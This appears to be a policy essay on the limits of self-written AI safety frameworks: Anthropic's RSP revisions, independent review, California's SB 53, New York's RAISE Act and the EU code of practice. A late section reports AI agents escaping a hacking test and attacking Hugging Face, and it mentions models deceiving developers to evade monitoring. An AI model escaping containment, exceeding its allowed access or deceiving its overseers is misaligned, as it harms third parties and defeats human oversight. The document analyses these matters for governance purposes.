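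## What independent checkers can and cannot do when a company writes its own rules

An auditor who compared Lehman's risk in December 2007 with the limit on file would have found no breach, because the bank raised the limit the following month and backdated the increase. The auditor could have objected to the backdating, but independence from management would not have given the auditor a stricter limit to apply.

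### The argument and the replies to it

The argument applies to any company that controls the rules its checkers use:

1. A checker with no power over a rule can report only departures from the rule as it stands.
2. The company can change the rule, or what it means, before any departure happens.
3. So making the checker independent does not settle how strict the rule is.

An independent checker can press a company to justify its decisions better even when the company has not broken its own rules. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, although nobody had accused Anthropic of breaking its policy. When METR (2026) published the review in May, it expected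 Anthropic to revise the public report. But METR had no external standard for how strong such an argument must be. Without one, a reviewer can show that a decision is badly supported, but not that the company had no right to make it.

Anthropic's board has to approve amendments to the rules the company writes for itself, which is an obstacle if the directors are willing to refuse. However, directors usually hear the case for a change from the executives who propose it. The board also has no vote on how to interpret the rules, which the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) decides.

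Publicity is another obstacle to a company changing its own rules. According to GovAI, some people lost trust in Anthropic's commitments after it rewrote its policy in February. Publicity did not prevent that rewrite, and smaller amendments attract much less attention. In May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote so that one of its security standards no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, meaning employees who can get access to the systems that process a model's weights. Eight days later, it applied that standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4.

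Anthropic had a plausible reason for easing its security standard. The standard was for models that could help many people make weapons, and users are more likely to get unguarded access to such a model by bypassing its safeguards than through theft by one of a few employees. But anyone who checked the company's security the following week would have measured it against the easier version.

The best reply to this argument is that early rules are often wrong. Anthropic's 2023 policy required a safety margin that the company's testing methods could not establish with confidence. It also required stronger safeguards for models that reached a set level of ability to copy themselves and survive without human help, but Anthropic later decided that models at that level did not need them. Holding the company to both rules would have wasted scarce staff time. The argument therefore shows that deciding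 who may change the rules is separate from deciding who checks compliance, but not that a company should never change its rules.

Independent checking still helps, because it makes secret breaches risky. A company that expects its auditors to find a breach has a reason to change the rule openly instead, and directors, staff and journalists can then object to the change.

### A score of 62 against a limit of 50

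Suppose a developer tests each new model on 100 tasks that a person making a biological weapon would have to complete, such as working out why an experiment failed. Staff run the test with the model's safeguards switched on. The developer's framework forbids the general release of any model that completes more than 50 tasks, and its latest model completes 62.

The company could improve its safeguards and repeat the test. If the score falls to 44, the framework may have worked as intended, or the engineers may have adjusted the safeguards to suit those 100 tasks in particular. In the second case, the model might still score 57 on 100 new tasks of the same difficulty.

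The company could also hold the release, which complies with the framework. But the model may still be dangerous if staff keep using it internally.

Managers might instead argue that 15 of the 62 completed tasks should not count, because the answers are in any textbook. The score would drop to 47 without any change to the text, so there would be no board vote or change log entry. The managers may be right, but an auditor should ask whether they looked equally hard for mistakes that had lowered the score. If the graders had wrongly failed the model on 8 tasks, the corrected score would be 62 − 15 + 8 = 55, still over the limit.

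The board could also raise the limit to 65, or the company could simply release the model in breach of its framework.

| Response | Who could detect a problem | Who could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Add safeguards; the score falls to 44 | Internal auditors or outside testers, using tasks the engineers have not seen | A safety officer who can hold the release until someone runs the new tasks |
| Hold the release | Internal auditors, by checking whether staff still use the model | An officer whose power to hold also covers internal use |
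| Reinterpret the test; the score becomes 47 | Internal auditors, if they may judge the interpretation as well as compliance | An interpreter who does not answer to the managers who want the release |
| Raise the limit to 65 | Anyone who reads the change log | An independent body that must approve amendments |
| Release in breach | Internal auditors, a compliance officer or an employee who reports it | An officer or committee with a veto |

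An independent checker is most useful when a company openly breaks its own rules. If a model scores 62 on a test and the company's limit for release is 50, for example, identifying the breach takes no judgement. But the company has little reason to break the rule openly when it can release the same model by reinterpreting the test or raising the limit. A long record without breaches is therefore weak evidence that a framework has restrained the company.

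### Anthropic's policy from version 2.2 to version 3.4

In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from May 2025, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. It also promised that if it could not yet protect a model well enough against theft, it would pause training any model at least as capable.

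This promise had an exception. GovAI explains that under the first version of the policy, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic itself would have judged whether a rival's safeguards were equivalent.

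The company then published five more versions in less than five months.

| Version (2026) | Main changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0, February 24 | Drops the pause commitment; turns some future safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry; replaces the AI research thresholds; adds Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals | Looser on future safeguards, but more disclosure |
| 3.1, April 2 | Defines the AI research threshold as doubled progress in AI capabilities, not doubled productivity of researchers | Rules out an easier way to cross the threshold |
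| 3.2, April 29 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) demand outside reviews and approve the reviewers; guarantees it regular briefings | Tighter |
| 3.3, May 26 | Narrows the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Harder to cross |
| 3.4, July 8 | Narrows the AI research threshold; lets fewer staff see unredacted Risk Reports; requires Anthropic to disclose each redaction in the public version | Mixed |

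Anthropic said its main reason for the February rewrite was a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It therefore separated what it would do regardless of competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do, and moved protection against theft by well-resourced states into the second group.

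The AI research thresholds changed the most. Version 2.2 had two, and a model would cross the lower one if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The company would then have to write an "affirmative case", arguing with evidence that it had reduced the risk from models pursuing the wrong goals to an acceptable level. Anthropic removed the lower threshold two weeks after deciding, with some doubt, that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it.

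That looks convenient, but there is a reasonable defence. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had been pushing for it for about a year, so the doubts about Opus 4.6 probably did not prompt it. Anthropic had also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 so that it would not rely only on its uncertain judgement about the threshold. The company still gave up a duty it might soon have had to perform.

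Version 3.0 kept one AI research threshold, roughly the higher of the previous two. A model would cross it by compressing two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. In July, Anthropic excluded cases where AI tools only keep overall progress from slowing. Suppose AI models had been improving ninefold a year, but would now improve only threefold a year without help from AI. If AI tools restore the ninefold rate, they have doubled the rate of progress, because two years of threefold improvement also gives ninefold. The threshold is still not crossed, because overall progress is no faster than before. Anthropic excluded these cases because it wants to detect runaway self-improvement, and progress that has only held steady may well stay steady.

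The May change also narrowed the weapons threshold. Version 3.0 covered models that could significantly help, for example, a moderately funded team with expert backing to make weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Since version 3.3, the threshold has covered only models that can replace experts so rare that there may be just hundreds in the world. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August report, Mowshowitz called this a reasonable main scenario but worried about ignoring other routes to a weapon.

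The July version also reduced the number of Anthropic employees who can check a Risk Report. Under version 3.0, all staff with ordinary clearance were to see the unredacted text. Now at least 200 employees must see it, and the others get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic explained that some information is too sensitive to circulate widely in a growing company. The full text still reaches far more people than sit on a board, and under version 2.2 most staff saw only summaries of the equivalent reports. But employees who get the redacted version can't object to the public version omitting a passage they haven't seen.

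By contrast, the LTBT's new powers let its trustees order a review that management does not want. The trustees had not yet used this power when Mowshowitz wrote about the August report, and he thought they should at least use it for the next report.

### GovAI's assessment

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who assessed version 3.0 for GovAI, disliked the new version at first but became more positive as they studied it. Their main concern was the loss of the pause commitment. Releasing a model in breach of it would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps the attention of regulators. They did not expect the same reaction if Anthropic published a report admitting that the risk was unacceptably high and released the model anyway. They were less worried than some other critics, partly because they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, though it did pause in November.

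They also pointed out that Anthropic would still set its own goals, judge its own progress and choose what to redact. They feared that other companies would weaken their promises without publishing more in return. They thought Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals, or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability. They added that if the problem is collective action, the company should campaign harder for regulation. Amodei has since partly done this by outlining legislation that would cover risk assessment, auditing and the pace of development.

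In the rewrite's favour, Williams and Freund noted that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard. It had also promised a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if the cost was comparable. They valued the Risk Reports for covering models used only inside the company and for explaining why Anthropic had decided to go ahead.

Most persuasively, they compare the company's three options. It could have kept the promise and paused, but it believed it would then have lost its influence on safety. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have rewarded it for arguing that its contribution to the risk was small. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the third because a commitment that a company will not follow can mislead people who rely on it.

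Anthropic had another reason for the rewrite that also involved incentives. Under the old policy, declaring that a threshold had been crossed could have led to very expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it. A company gains more by interpreting the evidence in its own favour when the rules it writes for itself carry stricter consequences.

### The threshold Anthropic declared in November

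This reasoning has since been tested once. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed on November 10, in an amendment to its share-offering document, that it had met the AI research threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had published a safety assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it concluded, with some uncertainty, that this model had not met the threshold. The two statements are consistent because the policy allows the company to count expected as well as observed acceleration.

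This is some evidence that a company declares a threshold more readily when doing so has milder consequences. But Anthropic was about to sell shares, and securities law penalises companies that leave important facts out of an offering document. Anthropic might have made the same disclosure under the old policy for fear of investors' lawsuits.

The rewrite greatly changed what the policy requires. Version 2.2 would have required, at a minimum, security able to stop a state from stealing any model capable of dramatically accelerating AI progress. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to pursue ambitious security research, keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development, test its models' alignment systematically and report on its progress.

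The November decision may not make an outside review compulsory. Anthropic must commission one if a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that the company has concluded crosses the threshold. The LTBT can decide on its own that a report is heavily redacted, but it cannot make the company conclude that a model has crossed the threshold. Without that conclusion, the trustees would have to use their separate power to demand a review.

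Outside experts had already disagreed about whether the company had reached the threshold of a twofold acceleration in AI progress. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version, Anthropic called it plausible that the factor exceeded two. METR used figures from the private report to calculate a factor of 1.97, which is 1.5 percent below the threshold. No measurement of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

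METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models posed little risk of catastrophe on July 15, the date the report covered, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded from METR's findings and the policy that the company had crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report.

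Anthropic had last revised the threshold on July 8, a week before the date its report covered. The revision probably made little difference, because the company's progress was speeding up rather than holding steady. But when a measurement is this close to a threshold, a small change in wording can decide the result.

METR had unusually good access, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that this evidence could help other developers go faster. METR could still tell the public its main conclusions about risk and that evidence had been redacted. Readers who want to know whether Anthropic applied its threshold correctly therefore have to trust either the company or METR.

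### Enforced self-regulation

Anthropic reduced its incentive to deny crossing a threshold by making the consequences less severe. A government could instead keep the consequences severe and give someone outside the company a say in the rule. The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite proposed a way to do this in *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982).

Under Braithwaite's scheme, each company writes rules to suit its own business, and a government agency either ratifies them or sends them back as too weak. Breaking a ratified rule is against the law. The company pays for a compliance group to enforce the rules, and the agency checks that the group is doing its job. If management overrules the compliance group, the head of compliance must tell the agency and can be prosecuted for not doing so.

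Like the SEC's rule for investment funds, that duty makes staying silent riskier for the officer than speaking up. It also gives the officer leverage inside the company, because they can tell the chief executive that overruling the decision will bring a call from the regulator.

In the example of the model that scored 62, the company could not raise the limit to 65 until the agency agreed. If the compliance head refused to discount the 15 textbook tasks and the chief executive discounted them anyway, the agency would find out. The company would still have written the test and proposed the original limit of 50, so it could use its technical knowledge without making the final decision.

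Braithwaite expected companies to write rules that fitted their work better than uniform regulations, update those rules faster and feel more committed to them. He also saw two drawbacks: an agency would have to read a different rulebook for every company, and companies might write rules that evaded the purpose of the law. The extra reading would be modest for frontier AI, where METR counted only twelve companies with safety frameworks. Evasion is the more serious risk, because to detect it the agency would need people who could tell a demanding capability test from an easy one.

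A regulator that reviews a company's own rules may approve weak ones if it cannot challenge the company's engineers. American coal mining illustrates the risk. The operator of an underground mine writes its own plan for keeping the roof from collapsing, and needs the federal mine safety agency's approval before using or revising it. In August 2007, the Crandall Canyon mine in Utah collapsed, trapping six miners, who died. Three rescuers were killed later that month. The Labor Department's inspector general found that the agency could not show it was right to approve the mine's plan.

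Another approach is for a government to require companies to study their own risks and plan how to control them, without approving every rule in advance. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer analysed this approach in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). A government can instead tell companies which technology to use or limit the harm they cause. Coglianese and Lazer argued that mandatory planning makes most sense when companies differ too much for one technology to suit them all and the government cannot easily measure the results. Both conditions hold for frontier AI.

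United States food safety rules require a fish processor to identify the points at which its product could become dangerous, set its own limits, such as a cooking temperature, and keep records for inspectors. Massachusetts is less strict with large users of toxic chemicals, which must plan how to use less of them but can decide whether to carry out the plan.

Some evidence suggests that planning requirements work. Lori Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007) found that factories in 14 states that required pollution-prevention planning reduced their toxic releases more than factories elsewhere. Such planning can also reveal ways to save money, so some of those factories may have gained by following their plans. An AI developer often saves nothing by delaying a profitable model. Coglianese and Lazer warned that when a company's interests diverge from the public's, it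 may produce a plan and do little else. Braithwaite's requirement of outside approval is therefore the more important addition for decisions about releasing models.

### Safeguards on amendment

A developer can adopt part of Braithwaite's scheme voluntarily by making its own rules harder to loosen.

The strongest safeguard is to require approval from someone outside management. Anthropic could replace the LTBT's present right to be consulted on amendments with a veto. The veto should cover only changes that loosen the policy, so that the trustees could not block a stricter rule. A change would count as loosening if any model the old text would have stopped could pass under the new one. Raising the limit from 50 to 65 would clearly count, because every model scoring from 51 to 65 would then pass. Version 3.0 would have been harder to classify, since it removed some commitments and added others,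 but the trustees could have voted on the removals separately.

A veto over amendments would also make reinterpretation more tempting, since the company could still turn 62 into 47 that way without asking anyone. The policy should therefore require the RSO to put important interpretations in writing, and the trustees to approve any that change whether a model may be released. The trustees would need their own technical advisers to judge these interpretations.

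A less burdensome option is a notice period, which Anthropic's policy does not require. Waiting 30 days before a change takes effect would give researchers time to find loopholes and employees time to object. American federal agencies generally have to wait 30 days after publishing a new rule before it takes effect, but they can make an exception for a rule that relieves a restriction, because the delay exists to protect the people who must comply. A company's own safety rules protect outsiders, so Anthropic should be able to tighten its policy at once but have to wait before loosening it.

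Anthropic plans a further policy framework on the speed of AI development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The company could publish a draft and invite comments before adopting the final text.

Notice works better if readers can see exactly what has changed. Anthropic's list of versions includes marked-up comparisons for 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 but not for 3.0, although 3.0 was a complete rewrite and a line-by-line comparison would have been hard to follow. The company does this well for its safety goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original wording and target date of goals that have been completed or significantly changed. One goal, set in February, was to build an internal method of finding ways around its safeguards that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays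 to look for them. Anthropic announced that it had met this goal in October, almost three months early, and readers can compare its account of the result with the original goal.

A company should also not change a limit while a decision under that limit is pending. Mowshowitz accepts that developers must sometimes loosen their rules, but he wants a much stricter standard for changes prompted by a pending event. If a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, he expects the company to change the threshold or find another way to ignore the result. He would rather the company keep to the rule and accept some disadvantage, because people rushing to release a model are good at finding reasons why a result should not count.

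The freeze on amendments should apply to each model separately. A complete freeze would be impractical because a company that releases a major model every few months nearly always has a decision pending. The limits in force on the day a model's testing begins would govern that model until the company decides whether to release it, and any new limit would apply only to later models. In the example, the board could still adopt a limit of 65, but the model that scored 62 would need better safeguards before release. If the old limit was plainly a mistake, the trustees could grant an exception for that model and publish their reasons. Auditors would also have to watch for a company that retrains a model slightly and calls it a new one.

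Finally, the company should publish its independent checkers' dissent. When the Financial Accounting Standards Board adopts an accounting standard, it prints the objections of members who voted against it. Anthropic's policy requires it to consult the LTBT on amendments but not to disclose what the trustees advised. If three of five trustees had opposed dropping the pause commitment, the public might never have known. Publishing their objections would not have stopped the change, but it would have given investors, employees and lawmakers an informed opinion from people with no financial interest in the company. Some trustees might speak less frankly if their words would become public, so the company could publish a short statement of reasons and keep the discussion private.

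## Laws that bind AI developers to their published frameworks

A developer that makes its own framework harder to loosen can later repeal that safeguard. A statute can remove this option without setting any safety limits itself, by requiring each company to publish rules and obey them. If a developer then released the model that scored 62 on the weapons test, against its own limit of 50, it would break the law and not only a promise.

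American regulators have long treated privacy policies in a similar way. Federal law did not require most companies to have one, but the Federal Trade Commission could sue a company that published a policy and broke it, because doing so deceived customers. The new AI laws also require the developer to publish a framework. They still demand less than Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, because no agency has to approve the developer's rules.

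### California's SB 53

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these companies to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a weapons attack or a loss of control.

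The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, outside assessment, the risks of using models internally, and internal governance to make sure that staff carry out the framework. The law does not require a safety officer, a board committee or an internal auditor. A company whose head of research approves every release could comply by describing that arrangement and following it. But a company that writes a stronger arrangement into its framework must follow it, so if the framework requires a safety officer's approval, a release without that approval is illegal.

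SB 53 also changes directors' position under Delaware's Caremark cases. A director who knowingly lets a company breach a framework that SB 53 requires it to follow is allowing a violation of law, whereas directors could previously have treated the breach as a business risk.

A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but it can use the new text immediately. Its board could raise a limit from 50 to 65 on Monday, on Tuesday release a model that scored 62, and publish the justification four weeks later. No one has to accept the justification. If the company reinterprets the test without changing the text, it may not have to explain anything.

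Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and large developers may not misstate their compliance with their frameworks. Statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time are exempt. Developers can redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit. They must also keep the redacted text for five years, so an investigator could later compare the two versions.

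The law protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who made the report every month, and brief officers and directors every quarter, excluding any officer or director the report accuses. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed the group of protected employees. A product engineer who notices a skipped test may not be in that group. California's general whistleblower law would probably still protect the engineer, because it covers employees who report violations of any state statute, and skipping a test that the framework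 requires is now such a violation.

According to the law firm O'Melveny, only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty, which depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. That maximum is less than 0.001% of what Anthropic expects to raise from its share sales.

The first public dispute under SB 53 was about how to interpret OpenAI's framework. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only if a model could also act on its own for long periods, but conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Fortune (2026) reported that the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In September the same group alleged that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments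 it had committed to, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

A court could reject a company's reading of its own framework, which neither an internal auditor nor an outside reviewer can do. But judges would have to work from the company's wording, and ambiguous rules are hard to enforce. Enforcement also requires someone to notice the breach. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The legislature dropped that requirement, so the state depends heavily on employees, watchdogs and company disclosures to learn of breaches.

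### New York and the threat of federal pre-emption

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to the law firm Davis Polk, large developers will have to implement, publish and follow a framework and report safety incidents. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendments adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%. The maximum penalty is now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

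The more important difference between New York and California may be the regulator. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes broad rulemaking and enforcement powers for New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The department's cybersecurity rules already require a financial company's head of information security to report to the board in writing every year, and its chief executive to sign a yearly statement on whether the company complied. The department could try to write similar rules for AI developers, if its powers under the Act extend that far. Such rules would be the first external standard in American law for how a developer's safety officer reports to the board.

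Congress could override both states' laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*). An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. An agency can override a state law only if Congress has given it that power. Otherwise, it has to persuade a court that the state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, has opposed each federal attempt on similar grounds (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*).

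Congress does have that power. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a bipartisan House proposal from June that had not become law by early December. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive November's midterm elections but thinks the new Congress could pass a federal standard. The effect on developers' frameworks would depend on what replaced the state laws. A federal duty to meet a minimum level of safety would be stronger than SB 53, while three years without any duty would again leave the frameworks to the companies' discretion.

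### The European code

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", which include large-scale harm to public health or safety. This duty comes from the Act itself, so a provider cannot escape it by publishing a weak framework. A voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but it must still obey the Act and show by other means that it does.

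Commitment 8 of the code allocates responsibility inside the company. It resembles the three lines model, with oversight by the board added.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who could hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and mitigates risk | A board committee or another suitable independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives in charge of research or products |
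| Support and monitoring | Helping the risk owners and checking their work | An executive such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or products |
| Assurance | Telling the board or another independent body whether the processes are adequate | A head of internal audit, with outside help as appropriate |

A company that follows this allocation can presume that it has met that part of the commitment. Another arrangement may also be acceptable, but the company would have to defend it. Jared Kaplan could be a risk owner at Anthropic, but as chief science officer he would not fit the description of the executive who supports and monitors the owners. The code, which Anthropic signed but did not write alone, therefore separates two jobs that the company's voluntary policy lets one person hold.

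The duties for new models began in August 2025, and models that were already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and fine it up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Signatories must send the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy of any updated framework within five business days of confirming the update, along with a record of what changed and why. That is faster than California's 30 days and gives the regulator text that the public may not see. The AI Office does not approve changes in advance, so a looser rule can apply before an official has read it. But the office can then object that the company no longer mitigates its risks adequately. SB 53 gives California's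 Attorney General no clear basis for that objection. The usefulness of this power will depend on whether the office has staff who can challenge a developer's technical arguments.

### Anthropic's two frameworks

In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53. The framework covers risks from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from AI sabotage and loss of control. Anthropic said it would keep its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as a separate, voluntary safety policy, which could go beyond legal requirements or differ from them.

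| | Frontier Compliance Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Why Anthropic has it | SB 53 requires one | Anthropic chose to have it |
| If Anthropic breaks it | The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation | SB 53 probably provides no penalty for the breach itself |
| If Anthropic changes it materially | It must publish the change and a justification within 30 days | Its own policy requires board approval and publication by the day the change takes effect |
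| If Anthropic makes misleading claims about it | SB 53, consumer law and securities law can apply | The same laws can apply |

The RSP contains most of the arrangements that make Anthropic's governance unusual, including the powers of the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) and the Long-Term Benefit Trust's right to demand an outside review. SB 53 protects these arrangements only as far as the compliance framework repeats them. If the RSP requires the RSO's approval for a release and the compliance framework does not, a release without that approval violates a voluntary policy but no law. An employee who reports the release would also have a weaker claim to legal protection.

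The Attorney General might argue that the RSP is legally binding too. SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, and the RSP fits that description. Anthropic could answer that the law requires only one framework and that it has named a different document as its own. No court has decided the question.

Anthropic has good reason to keep a voluntary document like the RSP, because it can set an ambitious goal there without risking a penalty for missing it. If the goal could appear only in a legally binding text, the company might not set it at all. The drawback is that readers may credit Anthropic for a promise in the RSP that regulators can't enforce because it isn't in the compliance framework. Anthropic could mostly fix this by marking each RSP commitment that also appears in the compliance framework. Readers could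 then easily see when the company removed a commitment from the framework, a change it may also have to justify.

### California's case against OpenAI

On November 16 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its AI agents' July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The agents had escaped from a test of their hacking ability. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned from Hugging Face that it had lost control of them.

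SB 53 was of little use in the incident itself. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, a state emergency official told an August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Under the statute, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

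The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws on its first page. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the civil code lets public officials act against a public nuisance, here an alleged danger to everyone who relies on connected computers. The complaint alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and gives this as a reason why the company's public assurances about monitoring and secure testing were misleading. Its introduction does not mention the Preparedness Framework by name. The complaint treats the alleged breach of OpenAI's own rules as evidence of deception and unsafe conduct, not as a separate offence with its own penalty.

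This approach lets Bonta show that OpenAI misled people by comparing what the company told them with what it did, without first settling what an ambiguous framework required. The nuisance claim does not depend on a promise, so a developer that had never published a framework could still be liable for running dangerous experiments without adequate containment.

Bonta is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation of the Unfair Competition Law, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to more than 80 losses of control during testing, and Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the penalty would be $400,000. It would be far larger if the court counted a violation for every customer who relied on a misleading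 statement. The request for a court order matters more, because an order telling OpenAI how to isolate its tests would be a safety rule that OpenAI could not amend.

The allegations are unproven. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It also pointed to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. In August, OpenAI had asked California to toughen SB 53, a law it once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules, including a "kill switch" of the kind he had rejected in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

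### Safety statements in a prospectus

Securities law covers a different set of statements, those in a company's offering document. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in a public offering can sue if the document contained a material falsehood or was misleading because it left out a fact. The company is liable even for an honest mistake. Directors can defend themselves by showing that they investigated reasonably, which gives them a personal reason to question safety claims before they sign. If an investor bought at Anthropic's offering price of $83 and the shares were worth $60 when the investor sued, the claim would be for up to $23 a share, less any part of the fall that the company could prove had other causes.

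The outcome depends partly on how precisely the company worded its statement. "We test every model for biological risks before release" is a statement of fact that a court can check, while "We believe our safeguards are adequate" is an opinion. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that an honest opinion can still mislead if the company leaves out important facts about its basis, such as a warning from its own experts. "We are committed to safety" is usually too vague to support a legal claim.

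Warnings about risk can also mislead. Alphabet, Google's parent company, told investors that privacy problems could hurt its business when, shareholders alleged, it already knew of a software flaw that had exposed users' data. A federal appeals court let their suit proceed in 2021, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. By the same reasoning, a developer should not describe its models escaping from tests as only a possibility if they have already done so.

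A published safety framework is harder to use in such a suit. In 2017 the same appeals court rejected a claim by shareholders of Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had broken the company's published code of ethics. The judges considered the code aspirational rather than a guarantee that everyone would obey it. A framework with numerical limits is more specific than most ethics codes, so a court might treat it differently, particularly if the company had told investors it was following the framework.

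A legal safe harbour also usually protects listed companies from liability for forward-looking statements if they add meaningful warnings. It does not cover initial public offerings, so Anthropic's plans in its offering document have less protection than the same plans in a later annual report. In either case, the law compensates investors for a fall in the share price. If a model harmed thousands of people who held no shares and the share price recovered by the next morning, investors would have little to claim and the people harmed would have no claim under securities law.

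### Whether liability leads to weaker promises

SB 53 can give developers a reason to word their commitments vaguely. Suppose one developer promises to test its safeguards in ten languages but tests them in only nine, while a rival promises "appropriate" testing and covers three. The first has broken its framework and the second probably has not, although the first has the safer model. The law's good-faith exception covers statements, but its text does not extend the exception to a breach of the framework.

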